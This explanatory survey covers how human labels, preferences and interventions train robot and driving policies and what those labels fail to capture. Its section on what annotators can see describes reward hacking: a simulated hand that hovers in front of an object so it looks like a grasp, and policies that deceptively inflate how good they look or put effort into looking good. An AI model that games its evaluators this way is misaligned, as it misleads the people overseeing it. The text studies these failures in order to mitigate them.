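# Human Feedback in Training Robots and Automated Vehicles: What Labels Convey and What They Miss

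## How a human judgement becomes training data

Robots and automated vehicles learn much of their behaviour from data, and people supply part of that data by making judgements. They draw boxes around pedestrians in camera images, mark a robot's attempt at a task as a success or a failure, choose the better of two driving manoeuvres, and take the controls when a machine is about to make a mistake. Developers convert each judgement into a target, a number, an ordering or an action that a learning algorithm can use.

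The algorithm adjusts the policy, the function that turns observations (camera images, speed, perhaps an instruction) into actions. A driving policy often outputs a trajectory, meaning the path and timing of a movement. Many recent robot policies are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction such as "wash the cup" and output actions.

The plainest way to train a policy is imitation. Developers collect $N$ pairs, each with an observation $o_i$ and the action $y_i$ that a skilled person took, and look for the parameters $\theta$ that make the average mismatch smallest:

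$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(y_i,\ \pi_\theta(o_i)\big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(o_i)$ is the policy's output and $L$ measures how far it is from the person's action. Distance is a crude standard because, as Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, two trajectories can be about equally far from the expert's while one is smooth and the other brakes and accelerates hard for no reason.

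The alternative is to train on consequences, using a reward function that gives each step or outcome a number. If successive steps earn $r_0, r_1, r_2, \dots$, the system is trained to maximise the expected total $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A value function estimates the total reward still to come from a given situation. If a cup is slipping from a robot's gripper, the value is low even before the cup hits the floor.

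Engineers can sometimes write the reward function themselves because a sensor measures what they care about. *Physical AI*, a survey of learning robots (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), describes a grasping system that compared pictures of a bin taken before and after each grasp to check whether the robot had picked something up. A program can also calculate the distance between a cup and its target from their positions, but it can't tell from those positions whether the cup is clean. For driving, Yang and colleagues list collisions, progress and smoothness among the things a rule can score, and note that fixed rules often miss whether a lane change is natural or a yield is well timed. Developers ask people for judgements mainly because a person watching can often tell such things without being able to write down how.

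### Four forms of feedback

An annotator is anyone who labels, scores or compares data for training or testing, such as a contractor at a labelling company, an engineer, or the owner of a household robot.

Scene labels describe what is present in sensor data. *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025) documents the labels in nuScenes, a public driving dataset. The labelling company Scale AI annotated each object twice per second of recording with one of 23 classes; attributes for visibility, activity and pose; an identifier that stays the same throughout the scene; and a box with a position, size and heading. In training, such a label serves as a target. The network predicts a box and class, and any difference from the annotator's adds to the error.

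An operator beside the robot, or an annotator who watches the video later, can instead judge the whole attempt. This outcome label is usually just success or failure. Developers use it as a reward in training, for instance 1 at the end of a successful attempt and 0 otherwise. They can also train a classifier on the labels and use it to score further attempts. One label may cover minutes of movement, and "success" does not show whether any of that movement was unsafe. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) warn in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* that unsafe behaviour can persist in a run that nominally succeeds.

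Preference labels record which of two behaviours an annotator judged better. Much of their appeal is that the annotator needs no skill at operating the robot. But according to Bıyık in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, each answer carries little information, so a robot may need many of them. Annotators can also rank several behaviours or score each one, for example as bad, good or very good. The robotaxi company Waymo has had people score driving trajectories. Developers use comparisons in training as a ranking. They either fit a reward model, a reward function learned from human judgements, so that the preferred behaviour gets the higher number, or shift the policy directly towards the preferred behaviour and away from the rejected one. They can also treat scores as a ranking, or use them directly as rewards.

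In an intervention, a person takes control from the system while it is running. When the system is a vehicle, this is called a takeover. The actions the person then gives are the correction, and they are most often used as actions for the system to imitate. That use assumes a lot about the correction. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) treats a demonstration as the best behaviour the person has in mind, but a correction only as a change $\Delta\xi$ to a stretch of trajectory $\xi$ such that $\xi + \Delta\xi$ is better than $\xi$. For example, a driver who swerves to avoid a cyclist has shown something better than hitting the cyclist, but may not have shown the best way to avoid them.

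*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) reviews other ways to interpret an intervention. Some work treats a correction as evidence that the person preferred it to what the robot was doing at that point. Other work uses the timing, since when a person steps in depends on how badly they think things are going. Bıyık also counts the absence of an intervention as mild approval, provided the person was present and able to step in. This condition matters because a supervisor who has stopped paying attention does not intervene either.

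An intervention can be interpreted in any of these ways only if the log records who was in control. Gao and colleagues recommend logging the action the policy proposed separately from the action the robot executed, and marking the periods before, during and after the intervention. Otherwise, a success that depended on human help is recorded as the policy's own.

### The road worker

Suppose roadworks have closed one lane with cones and a painted line. A worker beside the cones looks at an approaching car and waves it through the closed lane. The worker has the authority to direct traffic, so the car should cross the line slowly and follow the gesture.

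| Form of feedback | What it would record | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Scene label | A box around a construction worker, standing; boxes around the cones; the lane line | The wave, which car it is for, and the worker's authority to override the line |
| Outcome label | "Success": the car passed the roadworks and touched nothing | Whether the car responded to the worker or would have entered any closed lane |
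| Preference label | Crossing slowly is better than waiting at the line | The reason, and whether the order flips once the worker stops waving |
| Intervention | The car stops; the driver takes over and steers across the line at low speed | What the driver reacted to: the wave, the queue behind, or impatience |

The outcome label, the preference label and the correction all favour the right action in this scene, but none of them records that it is right only because the worker has the authority to override the lane marking, and only while the worker keeps signalling. A policy could still learn this condition from the raw images if someone thought to collect contrasting scenes as well, such as cones with no worker or a worker with a raised palm.

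The scene labels in nuScenes have no field for the condition. The dataset's data card, *NuScenes Dataset*, gives a pedestrian's possible activities as sitting or lying down, standing, and moving. This is a design choice rather than a technical limit, because labelling formats can hold more. OpenLABEL, published by the car-industry standards organisation ASAM, has room for actions, relations and contexts as well as boxes, so an annotator could record "worker directs car" if the instructions asked for it.

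### From intention to new data, and what drops out on the way

Several people handle a judgement before it changes a policy. The process starts before any annotator sees an image, with the intended behaviour, which is whatever the people responsible for a system want it to do, including expectations nobody has written down. They may all agree that a car should obey a worker directing traffic but never mention it, because it seems obvious or because they have not thought of roadworks.

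Someone then writes the annotation requirements, the rules on what annotators should label and how. Geometric rules are easy to write. Kognic's *Annotation Instructions*, a help page from a Swedish annotation company, gives the example that the box around a car should not include the side mirrors. A rule such as "Mark every person with authority over traffic" is much harder to apply. A reflective vest is a clue, but cyclists wear them too, and the writer has to decide what an annotator should do about a worker on a lunch break. Whatever the writer cannot define or does not foresee is left out of the labels.

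The annotator sees less than the driver saw. In frames half a second apart, an arm halfway through a wave can look like it is pointing at the cones. Annotators also make mistakes when they are rushed or tired.

A quality check compares the labels with the requirements. For nuScenes, Fong and colleagues describe checking the class and size of every tracked object and the position, orientation and attributes of every box, then watching rendered videos, where they found several objects without a box. Scale AI had also run its own rounds of checks but did not document them, so users of the dataset cannot tell which errors those rounds targeted. Because such checks only test whether labels follow the requirements, a label that follows a poor requirement will still pass.

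When several annotators answer the same question, developers combine their answers into one. AWS's labelling service, for instance, has a "consolidation" function for this step and attaches a confidence score to each bounding box. If only one annotator in three correctly recognises a gesture as a wave, a majority vote discards that answer, though agreement statistics may still flag the scene for a second look.

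Developers discard more information when they prepare the labels for training. The nuScenes annotators labelled construction workers as a separate class, but for the detection task the dataset's developers merged that class with adults, children and police officers into "pedestrian". They did so because some classes had only a handful of annotations, according to the supplement to *nuScenes* (2020). Rare scenes also have little weight in the imitation formula. A single roadworks scene among $N$ contributes $1/N$ of the average, so a policy can score very well on the average while getting that scene wrong.

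Developers test a policy before they deploy it, and the kind of test determines which losses they can still discover. An open-loop test compares the policy's plan with recorded data. A closed-loop test lets the plan act and the scene respond. According to *DriveE2E* (2025), an open-loop test takes the other road users and the car's own observations from the recorded data, while a typical closed-loop test uses algorithms to control the other road users and a simulator to generate the car's observations. If the recorded driver crossed the line and the policy plans to wait, the open-loop test measures the distance between the two paths but cannot show the worker waving harder or the queue growing. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that such distances often fail to measure collision avoidance, rule compliance or recovery from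 the policy's own mistakes. A closed-loop test could expose the problem with the road worker, but only if someone has programmed a simulated worker to wave.

In deployment, the policy's own actions determine what it observes next. Small errors can accumulate until the car is in a position that no demonstrator reached and no label covers. Deployment also produces new data, and developers choose which of it to keep. If they keep only the seconds around each takeover, they will have no record of a car that waited at traffic cones until a worker moved them. Developers also need to sort the records they keep. Gao and colleagues note that an attempt can fail because the robot drops a cup or because a camera freezes, and that only the dropped cup is informative about the robot's behaviour.

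### Wrong labels, and faithful labels that miss the intention

One kind of bad label is a wrong label, where the annotator broke the rule. For example, the annotator includes side mirrors in a box when the instructions exclude them, or marks a road worker as a traffic cone. More careful annotators, a second opinion and better checks all help, because the requirements define the correct answer and someone can compare the label with it.

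A label can be faithful to the annotation rule and still miss the intention, because the rule or the format could not express what people wanted. For example, "pedestrian, standing" is a faithful label for a worker who is waving a car through, but it omits the gesture. Other annotators following the same rule would give the same label, so hiring more of them would not add the missing information. Fixing the problem requires a different rule, format, or form of feedback.

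The same problem affects feedback other than scene labels. If the written criterion for success is "stayed in the open lanes", an annotator who follows it must fail the car that obeyed the worker. If the guidelines for comparisons put lane markings first, the annotator must prefer the car that waited at the line. A safety driver told to take over whenever the car leaves its lane will do so even when the car is right to leave it, and the recorded correction will teach the opposite of the intended behaviour.

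Annotators can label the same thing differently when a rule is ambiguous. Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues (2023), in *Automotive Perception Software Development*, quote an engineer in the Swedish car industry who had seen the same type of object given one class in one image and another class in the next, because "hundreds of annotation people have interpreted the specifications differently". If the specification allows both readings, the fault lies with the rule, not the annotators. Comparing labels can reveal these disagreements, but not the ambiguity when every annotator interprets the rule the same way.

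So telling the two failures apart requires the rule in force when the annotator made the label, and some account of what the people responsible wanted, as well as the label itself. nuScenes provides both its labels and its annotation instructions online. An account of the intended behaviour is harder to find because part of that behaviour consists of expectations that nobody wrote down.

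## What can be inferred from human choices in theory

To turn thousands of choices between pairs of clips into a reward for every step, developers have to assume something about how people choose. Different assumptions lead to different reward functions from the same labels. Mathematics can show what each assumption would let a developer infer, even with unlimited data and annotators who never get tired.

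### The standard model of a choice

Each clip usually shows a segment, meaning a short stretch of a trajectory. Call the two segments A and B, and let $R(A)$ be the sum of the rewards for the steps in A. The standard model gives the probability that the annotator chooses A over B as

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(A)-R(B))}}$$

Only the difference between the sums matters. Equal sums make the choice a coin flip, a difference of 1 gives A a 73 per cent chance, and a difference of 4 gives it 98 per cent. Statisticians have used this formula, the Bradley-Terry model, for paired comparisons since the 1950s. It treats a surprising choice as random error, which is likelier when the two segments are close. (Whether annotators who disagree are really making errors is something only agreement studies can measure.)

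Nobody can observe $R$ directly, so developers fit it. They start with a neural network that assigns a number to every step, add up the numbers for each segment, and use the formula to calculate how probable the annotators' actual choices were. Training then adjusts the network to make this loss as small as possible:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{\text{pairs}} \log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$$

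Suppose the network currently gives A a total of 3 and B a total of 1. Under the formula, the chance of choosing A is 88 per cent. The pair adds 0.13 to the loss if the annotator chose A and 2.13 if the annotator chose B. In the second case, training narrows the gap between the totals or reverses it. The fitted network is the reward model, and developers train the policy to maximise its output.

### Choosing by regret

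The standard model of human preferences counts only the rewards inside each segment. Suppose a robot is 5 steps from its goal and each step has a reward of −1. In segment A it moves 2 steps closer, and in segment B it moves 2 steps further away. The rewards in each segment sum to −2, so the model predicts a 50-50 split, although almost anyone watching would pick A.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people choose by regret, which measures how far a segment falls short of the best possible behaviour. Let $V^*$ be the total reward that an optimal policy would still collect from a given situation. When actions have predictable results,

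$$\text{regret}(A) = V^*(\text{start}) - \big(R(A) + V^*(\text{end})\big)$$

| | Sum of rewards | $V^*$ at start | $V^*$ at end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 2 steps closer | −2 | −5 | −3 | 0 |
| B: 2 steps away | −2 | −5 | −7 | 4 |

The regret model puts regret into the same S-shaped formula, with lower regret counting as better. A's advantage is 4, so the model predicts that about 98 per cent of choices go to A.

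Knox and colleagues also give a driving example. In one clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall, and the clip ends just before the impact. In another, a car that was about to crash suffers only a scrape. The first car has lost no reward by the time its clip ends, so that clip has the higher sum of rewards, but the regret model favours the second clip.

Reward and regret also differ when an action's result depends partly on chance. The regret of a step is then $V^*(s) - Q^*(s,a)$, where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected total reward from taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. Suppose the reward function penalises only collisions and lost time. A car that runs a red light and happens to meet nobody gets more reward than a car that stops, but its regret is higher because the expected penalty for a collision outweighed the time saved.

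To find out which model fits people better, Knox and colleagues recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and taught them a game in which a van crosses a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep lost 50, and road surfaces, coins and roadblocks changed the cost of a move by a dollar or two. After practicing, each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. The researchers dropped anyone who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 50 people and 1,812 preferences.

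Guessing at random would give an average loss of 0.69 per choice. The standard model's loss was 0.62 and the regret model's was 0.57, which means they gave the choices people actually made a typical probability of about 54 and 57 per cent, respectively. The regret model did better, but neither came close to predicting individual choices. Pairs whose sums differed by the same amount provided stronger evidence against the standard model. Among those pairs, people's choices still correlated with how much the van's prospects had changed between the start and end of the segment, which should not happen if only the sums mattered.

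The researchers also fitted reward functions to the choices and checked what behaviour those functions produced. With training sets of roughly 18 to 90 choices, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the standard model. With about 180 or more, both models always did. The standard model performed this well partly because the researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons solely to improve its performance.

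The experimenters had told participants exactly what everything was worth, so the study shows how people turn a known reward into choices in a small world where moves have predictable results. Someone judging how a robot loads a dishwasher, however, applies their own values and may have little idea what else the robot could have done.

### What unlimited choices would reveal

Suppose annotators followed one of these preference models exactly and compared every possible pair of segments repeatedly. The model is identifiable if the best-fitting reward function would always lead to the behaviour they wanted.

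Knox and colleagues prove that the regret model, which assumes people tend to prefer segments of behavior that are closer to optimal, is identifiable. Regret cannot fall below zero, and only optimal segments reach zero. Once annotators have compared all the segments, the optimal ones rank highest, and they show which actions are optimal in each situation.

The standard model fails in several settings, and the most relevant in practice involves tasks that end when the robot succeeds. Suppose a robot receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches its goal. Adding 2 to the reward for every step raises the sums of two equally long segments by the same amount, so every predicted choice between them stays the same. But the robot now receives 1 per step and maximizes its total reward by never reaching the goal. Preferences between equally long segments cannot rule out this reversed reward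 function. Developers can work around the problem by giving every attempt a fixed length, or by treating the time after the finish as extra steps with a reward of 0.

The regret and summed-reward models differ much less when the comparison is between whole attempts. They give the same choice probabilities if both attempts begin in the same situation and run to the end of the task, and actions have predictable results. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses whole trajectories for its simulated labels partly for this reason. However, whole-attempt comparisons, like outcome labels, make it harder to tell which part of a long attempt led to the label.

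All these results show what could or could not be inferred from the data if people chose in a certain way. In practice, no labelling project collects every comparison or employs annotators who follow a formula. How badly these limits affect a real project depends on its tasks and annotators, so a proof alone cannot determine it.

### Why the wrong model often works

If people choose by something like regret, it is odd that systems trained on the standard model work as well as they do. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2023) offers an explanation. In the earlier example of the car heading for the wall, a reward model can fit the annotator's choice by giving a low number to the moment when the car steers towards the wall, even though nothing has gone wrong yet. With enough such choices, the numbers approximate the optimal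 advantage, $Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$, which is how much worse an action is than the best one available. Developers then use those numbers as if they were rewards.

Using advantages as rewards does no harm if the advantages are perfectly accurate. The best action in every situation has an advantage of 0, and every other action has a negative advantage. A policy that always takes the best action therefore gets a total of 0, which no other policy can beat. Training may also go faster, because the learner can judge each action from its advantage without waiting for the consequences.

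However, fitted numbers contain errors, and choices between equally long segments do not determine the zero point. Suppose the best action in some situations gets +0.1 when it should get 0. If a robot can repeat a loop of such actions, it can collect reward forever and has no reason to finish, so a robot wiping a table might keep wiping. If every possible loop adds up to a negative number, the robot has an incentive to end the task as soon as it can, even if it was supposed to carry on.

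In 1,080 training runs on small grid worlds with simulated preferences, Knox and colleagues compared treating the fitted numbers as rewards with choosing the action that had the highest number. The two methods performed differently in only 75 runs, and the total around the best circle correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of them. Counting the time after the finish as steps worth 0 reduced the bias but did not remove it. The mistaken assumption therefore often does little harm, but developers who rely on it should check whether their robot finishes when it should.

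### Replies and tests since 2025

Annotators' choices also depend on what the developers ask. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to get people to choose the way the algorithm assumes they do. In the same kind of delivery game, they showed 39 participants each segment's summed reward, showed 43 its regret, and showed 42 neither. Nobody told the participants to use the numbers, but both displays shifted choices towards the corresponding model. Teaching people to calculate either quantity also worked, with 10 participants per group. But training in regret no longer changed participants' choices when they moved to a new game, possibly because the calculation had tired them.

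Changing only the question had smaller effects. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices towards summed reward. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" moved them slightly towards regret, but with 9 people per group the change was not statistically significant. The change may have been small because choices were already close to the regret model. In the new-game experiment, untrained participants' choices fitted the regret model better than the choices of participants trained on summed reward fitted the summed-reward model. This supports the 2022 finding, although some of the same researchers worked on both studies and the games were similar. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave robots to future work.

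*Residual Reward Models* (2025), a robotics paper, provides weaker evidence. Five volunteers compared robot segments on a screen that showed each segment's summed reward as a tiebreaker. In the kind of comparison the paper illustrates, most chose the segment with the lower sum because the higher-scoring movement looked clumsy or indirect. This result fits poorly with the standard model, but the study did not test regret. The displayed sums may also have influenced choices between segments that seemed about equally good, as they did in the delivery game.

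The main objection to the regret model is that it assumes annotators know too much. *SP3O* (2026) points out that people can judge regret only if they know what they want and understand how the robot's surroundings respond to its actions. That understanding seems plausible for a van on a grid, but much less so for a seven-jointed arm reaching into a cupboard, where an annotator may not know whether an awkward movement was the only one possible. *SP3O* proposes an intermediate model that partly accounts for what follows a segment without assuming this much knowledge.

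### What the annotator can see

Both models so far assume that the annotator saw what happened. If the annotator did not, their choices can reward behavior that only looks right. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used people's choices between video clips to train a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, the robot instead learned to hold its hand in front of the object, which looked like a grasp from the camera's angle.

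A made-up example shows why training can lead a robot to hover its hand in front of an object instead of grasping it. Suppose a real grasp is worth 10 and hovering is worth 0, but the two look identical on the only camera. An annotator who sees that image thinks a real grasp is 80 per cent likely, and so values it at 8. Suppose also that attempts to grasp succeed 60 per cent of the time, and that failures are visible and valued at 0. Attempts then appear to be worth 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 on average, while hovering appears to be worth 8 because it produces the same image as a real grasp every time. Training on these judgements favours hovering, although attempts are really worth 6 on average and hovering is worth nothing.

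Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove a general version in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. They assume that the annotator uses what is visible to form a belief about what happened, then chooses by the standard formula applied to the expected total reward. They also assume that a given situation always looks the same to the annotator. With unlimited comparisons, ordinary training then finds the policy that looks best. If this policy is worse than the optimal policy but looks better, it must have at least one of two faults compared with the optimal one.

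In deceptive inflation, a policy looks better to the annotator than the optimal policy does, and the annotator overestimates it more. The hovering hand is an example. The definition doesn't require the robot to intend this.

The opposite fault is overjustification, in which the policy puts real effort into looking good. For example, a kitchen robot might wash cups in a sink outside the camera's view. A clean cup is worth 10, and holding it up to the camera subtracts 2 for lost time. An annotator who has not seen the cup thinks it is 60 per cent likely to be clean, and so values the unseen work at 6 but a cup held up to the camera at 8. The robot therefore learns to show every cup, and the true value of its work drops from 10 to 8. A household might gladly accept that loss during the robot's first week because seeing the clean cups is reassuring, but this calculation doesn't include the value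 of reassurance.

Telling annotators to be more sceptical about what they can't see can just replace one fault with the other, because in these examples too much trust encourages inflation and too little encourages display.

Lang and colleagues show that developers who knew exactly what annotators believed could sometimes correct for the limited view, but that in other cases even unlimited data would leave the answer open. In the robot-hand example, a learner can infer from the annotator's choices only that the ambiguous picture is worth 8. A grasp worth 10 and a hover worth 0 fit, since 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, but so do a grasp worth 5 and a hover worth 20. Unless some other picture distinguishes a grasp from a hover, even a learner with a perfect model of the annotator cannot tell which pair of values is right.

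The researchers tested such a correction with a simulated annotator and simple software-installation tasks. Ordinary training failed to find the best policy in all four settings, while training that accounted for the annotator's limited view found it in three. The researchers attributed one of those three successes to luck, because their theory had predicted that the choices would not be enough to identify the best policy.

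The theorem compares policies at the end of ideal training, so it can't be used to predict how often a real robot will discover a trick like hovering. That depends on whether the robot tries it, how many clips annotators watch, and whether anyone checks the object afterwards.

### Whether more cameras would solve it

A second camera at the side would have shown that the hand was hovering, if the annotators had looked at both views. Extra views help when they let annotators tell apart situations that differ in value. If annotators could see every such difference and chose by the standard formula, unlimited comparisons of whole trajectories would determine each trajectory's total reward up to a constant, which would be enough to find the best policy.

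But each view lets the annotator distinguish only some situations. The side camera does not show whether the gripper is crushing a tomato. A force sensor would, if the annotator could interpret its readings. A policy trained with two cameras can still exploit whatever neither one shows.

Adding sensors to the robot does not by itself make human feedback more informative, because the limit is what the annotator sees. Lang and colleagues already assume that the policy observes everything. A car may carry lidar, radar and a ring of cameras while the annotator watches video from a front camera, in which a harsh stop looks much milder than it feels to a passenger.

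More footage also takes longer to watch. One remedy Lang and colleagues discuss is to combine a few demanding evaluations that use full information with many easier ones that use partial information. For robots, that could mean picking up every hundredth cup to see whether it is clean. The 2017 team found an even easier remedy for its own case. It added thick white lines to the scene as visual cues to make the existing view more informative.

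In some cases no new view is necessary. One of Lang and colleagues' examples is a software assistant that prints long logs to prove it has done the work, though its user would prefer not to read them. Developers can infer what the user wants if they know what the user believes when the log is empty, but these beliefs can differ from one person to the next.

### How much risk a reward function allows

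Even with a perfect view, an annotator's choices may leave open how much danger is acceptable. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, propose a test for this. Take a trip that succeeds, a trip that ends in a crash halfway, and a car that stays parked. Write $G$ for the total reward of each, and find the probability of success $p$ at which driving and staying parked score the same:

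$$G(\text{idle}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

If staying parked scores 0, a successful trip scores 10 and a crash scores −10, then $p$ is 0.5. Under this reward function, a car that crashes on up to half of its trips is at least as good as one that stays parked. People can compare that threshold with the risk they would accept.

Knox and colleagues applied the test to reward functions from ten research papers on learning to drive and could complete the calculation for nine. In seven of those, driving halfway and crashing scored higher than staying parked, so driving scored higher no matter how often the car crashed. The reward function published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, gives 1 point per metre of progress and deducts almost nothing for collision damage. On a 1-kilometre route, a crash at the halfway point scores about 501, and staying parked scores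 0.

The remaining two functions did rank the parked car above the crash, but their thresholds were very low. One, for turning at intersections, gives −10 for a collision, +1 for arriving and −0.01 for each fifth of a second. The totals are −10.1 for a crash, −1 for staying put until time runs out and 0.8 for success, so $p$ is about 0.83, or one crash for every five successful turns. Each turn is only about 20 metres long, which makes the threshold 0.11 kilometres per collision. The highest threshold, from a system called LeTS-Drive, was 1.02 kilometres per collision. A car at that threshold would crash about 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17.

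These functions trained research systems, mostly in simulators, and one of the seven came from a racing game. The distances also depend on assumptions about speed and route length, though changing those would hardly bring the results near human driving. One practical defence of the low penalties is that a system that is just starting to learn may learn never to move if it loses too much for every crash. Knox and colleagues reply that developers could start with a small penalty and raise it to its proper level as the driving improves.

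Engineers had written these functions by hand, and all eight teams that described their process had adjusted them by trial and error. Would human choices have done better? Comparisons between outcomes would at least have caught the seven functions that rank a crash above a parked car. They would not have set the threshold:

| | Crash | Parked | Success | $p$ | Crashes allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
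| Reward function 1 | −10 | 0 | 10 | 0.50 | 1 trip in 2 |
| Reward function 2 | −1,000 | 0 | 10 | 0.99 | 1 trip in 101 |

Anyone who ranks success above staying parked, and staying parked above a crash, agrees with both rows. The acceptable risk depends on how much worse the crash is, which the ranking doesn't show.

In principle, the standard model of choice can be used to infer how much worse one option is than another from how often people choose the worse one, but in practice this fails for crashes. Under this model, an annotator would choose a crash over staying parked about once in 22,000 comparisons if the crash were 10 points worse, and practically never if it were 1,000 points worse. A dataset with no such choices fits either value, and any that do appear are probably accidental.

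Annotators could instead compare gambles, such as a shorter route with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a collision against a guaranteed delay of five minutes. Developers can look for the most informative questions. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) does something similar for handwritten reward functions. It treats an engineer's function as evidence of the intended one, then proposes new driving scenes that would best narrow down what the engineer wants. In a simplified merging task, the car's behaviour in unseen scenes improved faster with this method.

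Answers about gambles also need interpreting, because people tend to give rare disasters more weight than their probability warrants. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simulates people who do this while judging a robot that moves among pedestrians. Its formula gives a one-in-a-thousand event a weight of roughly 4 per cent with a setting of 0.61 and 2 per cent with 0.69, both settings taken from earlier psychological research. A learner that assumed people weigh probabilities at face value chose worse actions than one that also estimated the distortion. The simpler learner did better when the simulated people did weigh probabilities at face value. The experiment had no human participants, so it shows that a learner performs worse with a wrong assumption, but not which assumption is right for real annotators.

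A person who refuses a route with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a collision may think a collision is extremely bad, or may be treating the chance as if it were one in thirty. This choice alone doesn't show which explanation is right. Even if developers could tell, they would still have to decide whether the car should copy the person's sense of the odds or only their view of how bad a collision is.

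## What practitioners report about writing annotation requirements

The theory of preferences assumes the annotator's question is already defined. In the car industry, someone has to write it as an annotation requirement, often for people at another company who know little about the car. Researchers in Gothenburg have twice interviewed people who write these requirements or depend on them.

### Who the researchers asked

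Between December 2021 and April 2022, Heyn and colleagues held seven group interviews with 19 people in the Swedish car industry, from three carmakers, a supplier and an annotation company. They then asked 25 workshop participants to vote on which problems mattered most. Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues (2023) used the same interviews to study requirements in general in *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*.

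For the second round, Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues held 19 interviews with 20 people between September 2024 and February 2025, reported in *RE for AI in Practice* (2025; RE stands for requirements engineering). They worked for a carmaker, five suppliers and four research organisations in two European countries and the UK. A companion paper, *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025), lists the same participants and sorts the labelling errors they described.

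The four papers are based on two sets of conversations, and some of the researchers worked on both. Employees of the annotation company Kognic co-wrote papers from each set. The participants were mostly engineers, product owners, quality experts and researchers. One was an "annotation expert", but nobody had the job title of annotator, so most of what the papers report about annotators' confusion is second-hand.

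### From a safety goal to a box

An engineer at a supplier told Heyn and colleagues that customers send very abstract requirements, such as never missing a pedestrian. The supplier has to turn these into requirements each component can meet. Habibullah and colleagues quote a participant who starts from a goal such as hitting an object no more than once in a billion hours, then divides it among the parts of the system. Another participant uses several sensors and algorithms in parallel, so that no single one has to catch every pedestrian.

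This method works less well when engineers apply it to the data. One engineer could estimate how accurate a driving function had to be, but not how precise the bounding boxes had to be, because that depended on how other developers' software used them. Those developers then had to translate the requirement themselves, and information was lost in the process. Another participant warned that a small error somewhere in the chain can make the whole system fail, so engineers cannot assume that slightly worse labels will produce only a slightly worse system.

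Some requirements are clear but impossible to meet. One participant described clients who ask for a certain precision and then send images in which nobody could achieve it. Others did not know what to ask for, such as whether a detector that finds every pedestrian is good enough if half of its detections are false.

Heyn and colleagues also found no agreed measure of annotation quality. One interviewee wondered whether an unsure annotator should guess or mark the object as unclear. In the workshop's vote on annotation problems, consistency came first with about five of the 31 votes (16 per cent), but several other problems got about four, so its lead means little. It is more telling that nobody voted for pixel precision, the easiest property to specify.

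### Five problems, and a label for each

Saeeda and colleagues sort the difficulties into edge cases, ambiguity, changing requirements, inconsistency and limited resources. Edge cases, ambiguity and limited resources each came up in more than 15 of the 19 interviews.

An edge case is a rare or unclear scene that the ordinary rules do not cover well. The study's example is whether a construction worker counts as a pedestrian. Suppose the instructions define pedestrians as people walking along or across the road. One annotator might draw a box around a worker kneeling beside a manhole, while another leaves the worker out. An emergency braking system needs that box, but it can treat the worker like anyone else on foot. A system that has to follow directions from workers controlling traffic must distinguish them from other people on foot. The person writing the rule therefore needs to know what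 the labels are for.

If the purpose is still open, asking for more classes than the first model needs is safer. One participant in Habibullah and colleagues' study does this to make datasets last. Developers can later merge the worker class into the pedestrian class, as the nuScenes team did, but they can't separate the two again without going back to the images.

Even a rule that sounds plain can be ambiguous. One interviewee said annotators interpret "mark only visible parts" differently. For example, if a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked car with one leg still hidden, one annotator might draw the box around only what the camera shows, while another might extend it to where the leg must be because they think the box should fit the whole person.

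The choice matters more if the car hides both legs. Suppose the camera is 1.5 metres above a flat road, the pedestrian is 20 metres away, and everything below 0.9 metres is hidden. Software that treats the bottom of the box as the point where the person touches the road would place the pedestrian at

$$20 \times \frac{1.5}{1.5-0.9} = 50 \text{ metres}$$

A car with lidar would probably not make this mistake, because it measures the distance directly. But the example shows that choosing "visible parts" affects how the car behaves as well as how annotators draw labels.

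Changing requirements cause trouble even when every version is clear. A participant in the companion study had worked with a class list, written in the United States, that left out trams. Adding a tram class halfway through a project leaves trams in earlier batches labelled as buses or trains, or not labelled. An expert at an annotation company described sending finished batches back for such corrections. Saeeda and colleagues heard that teams often changed requirements informally, without updating the documents or retraining the annotators. One research head could not trace which version of the annotations had caused which problem.

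Labels become inconsistent when people or companies apply different rules to the same thing. Habibullah and colleagues give the example of labelling whether another vehicle is "in our lane" while the recording car is changing lanes. One supplier could use the lane under the car's centre, and another could use the lane the car is moving into. Each supplier's labels would be internally consistent, so the conflict would appear only when the carmaker combined them.

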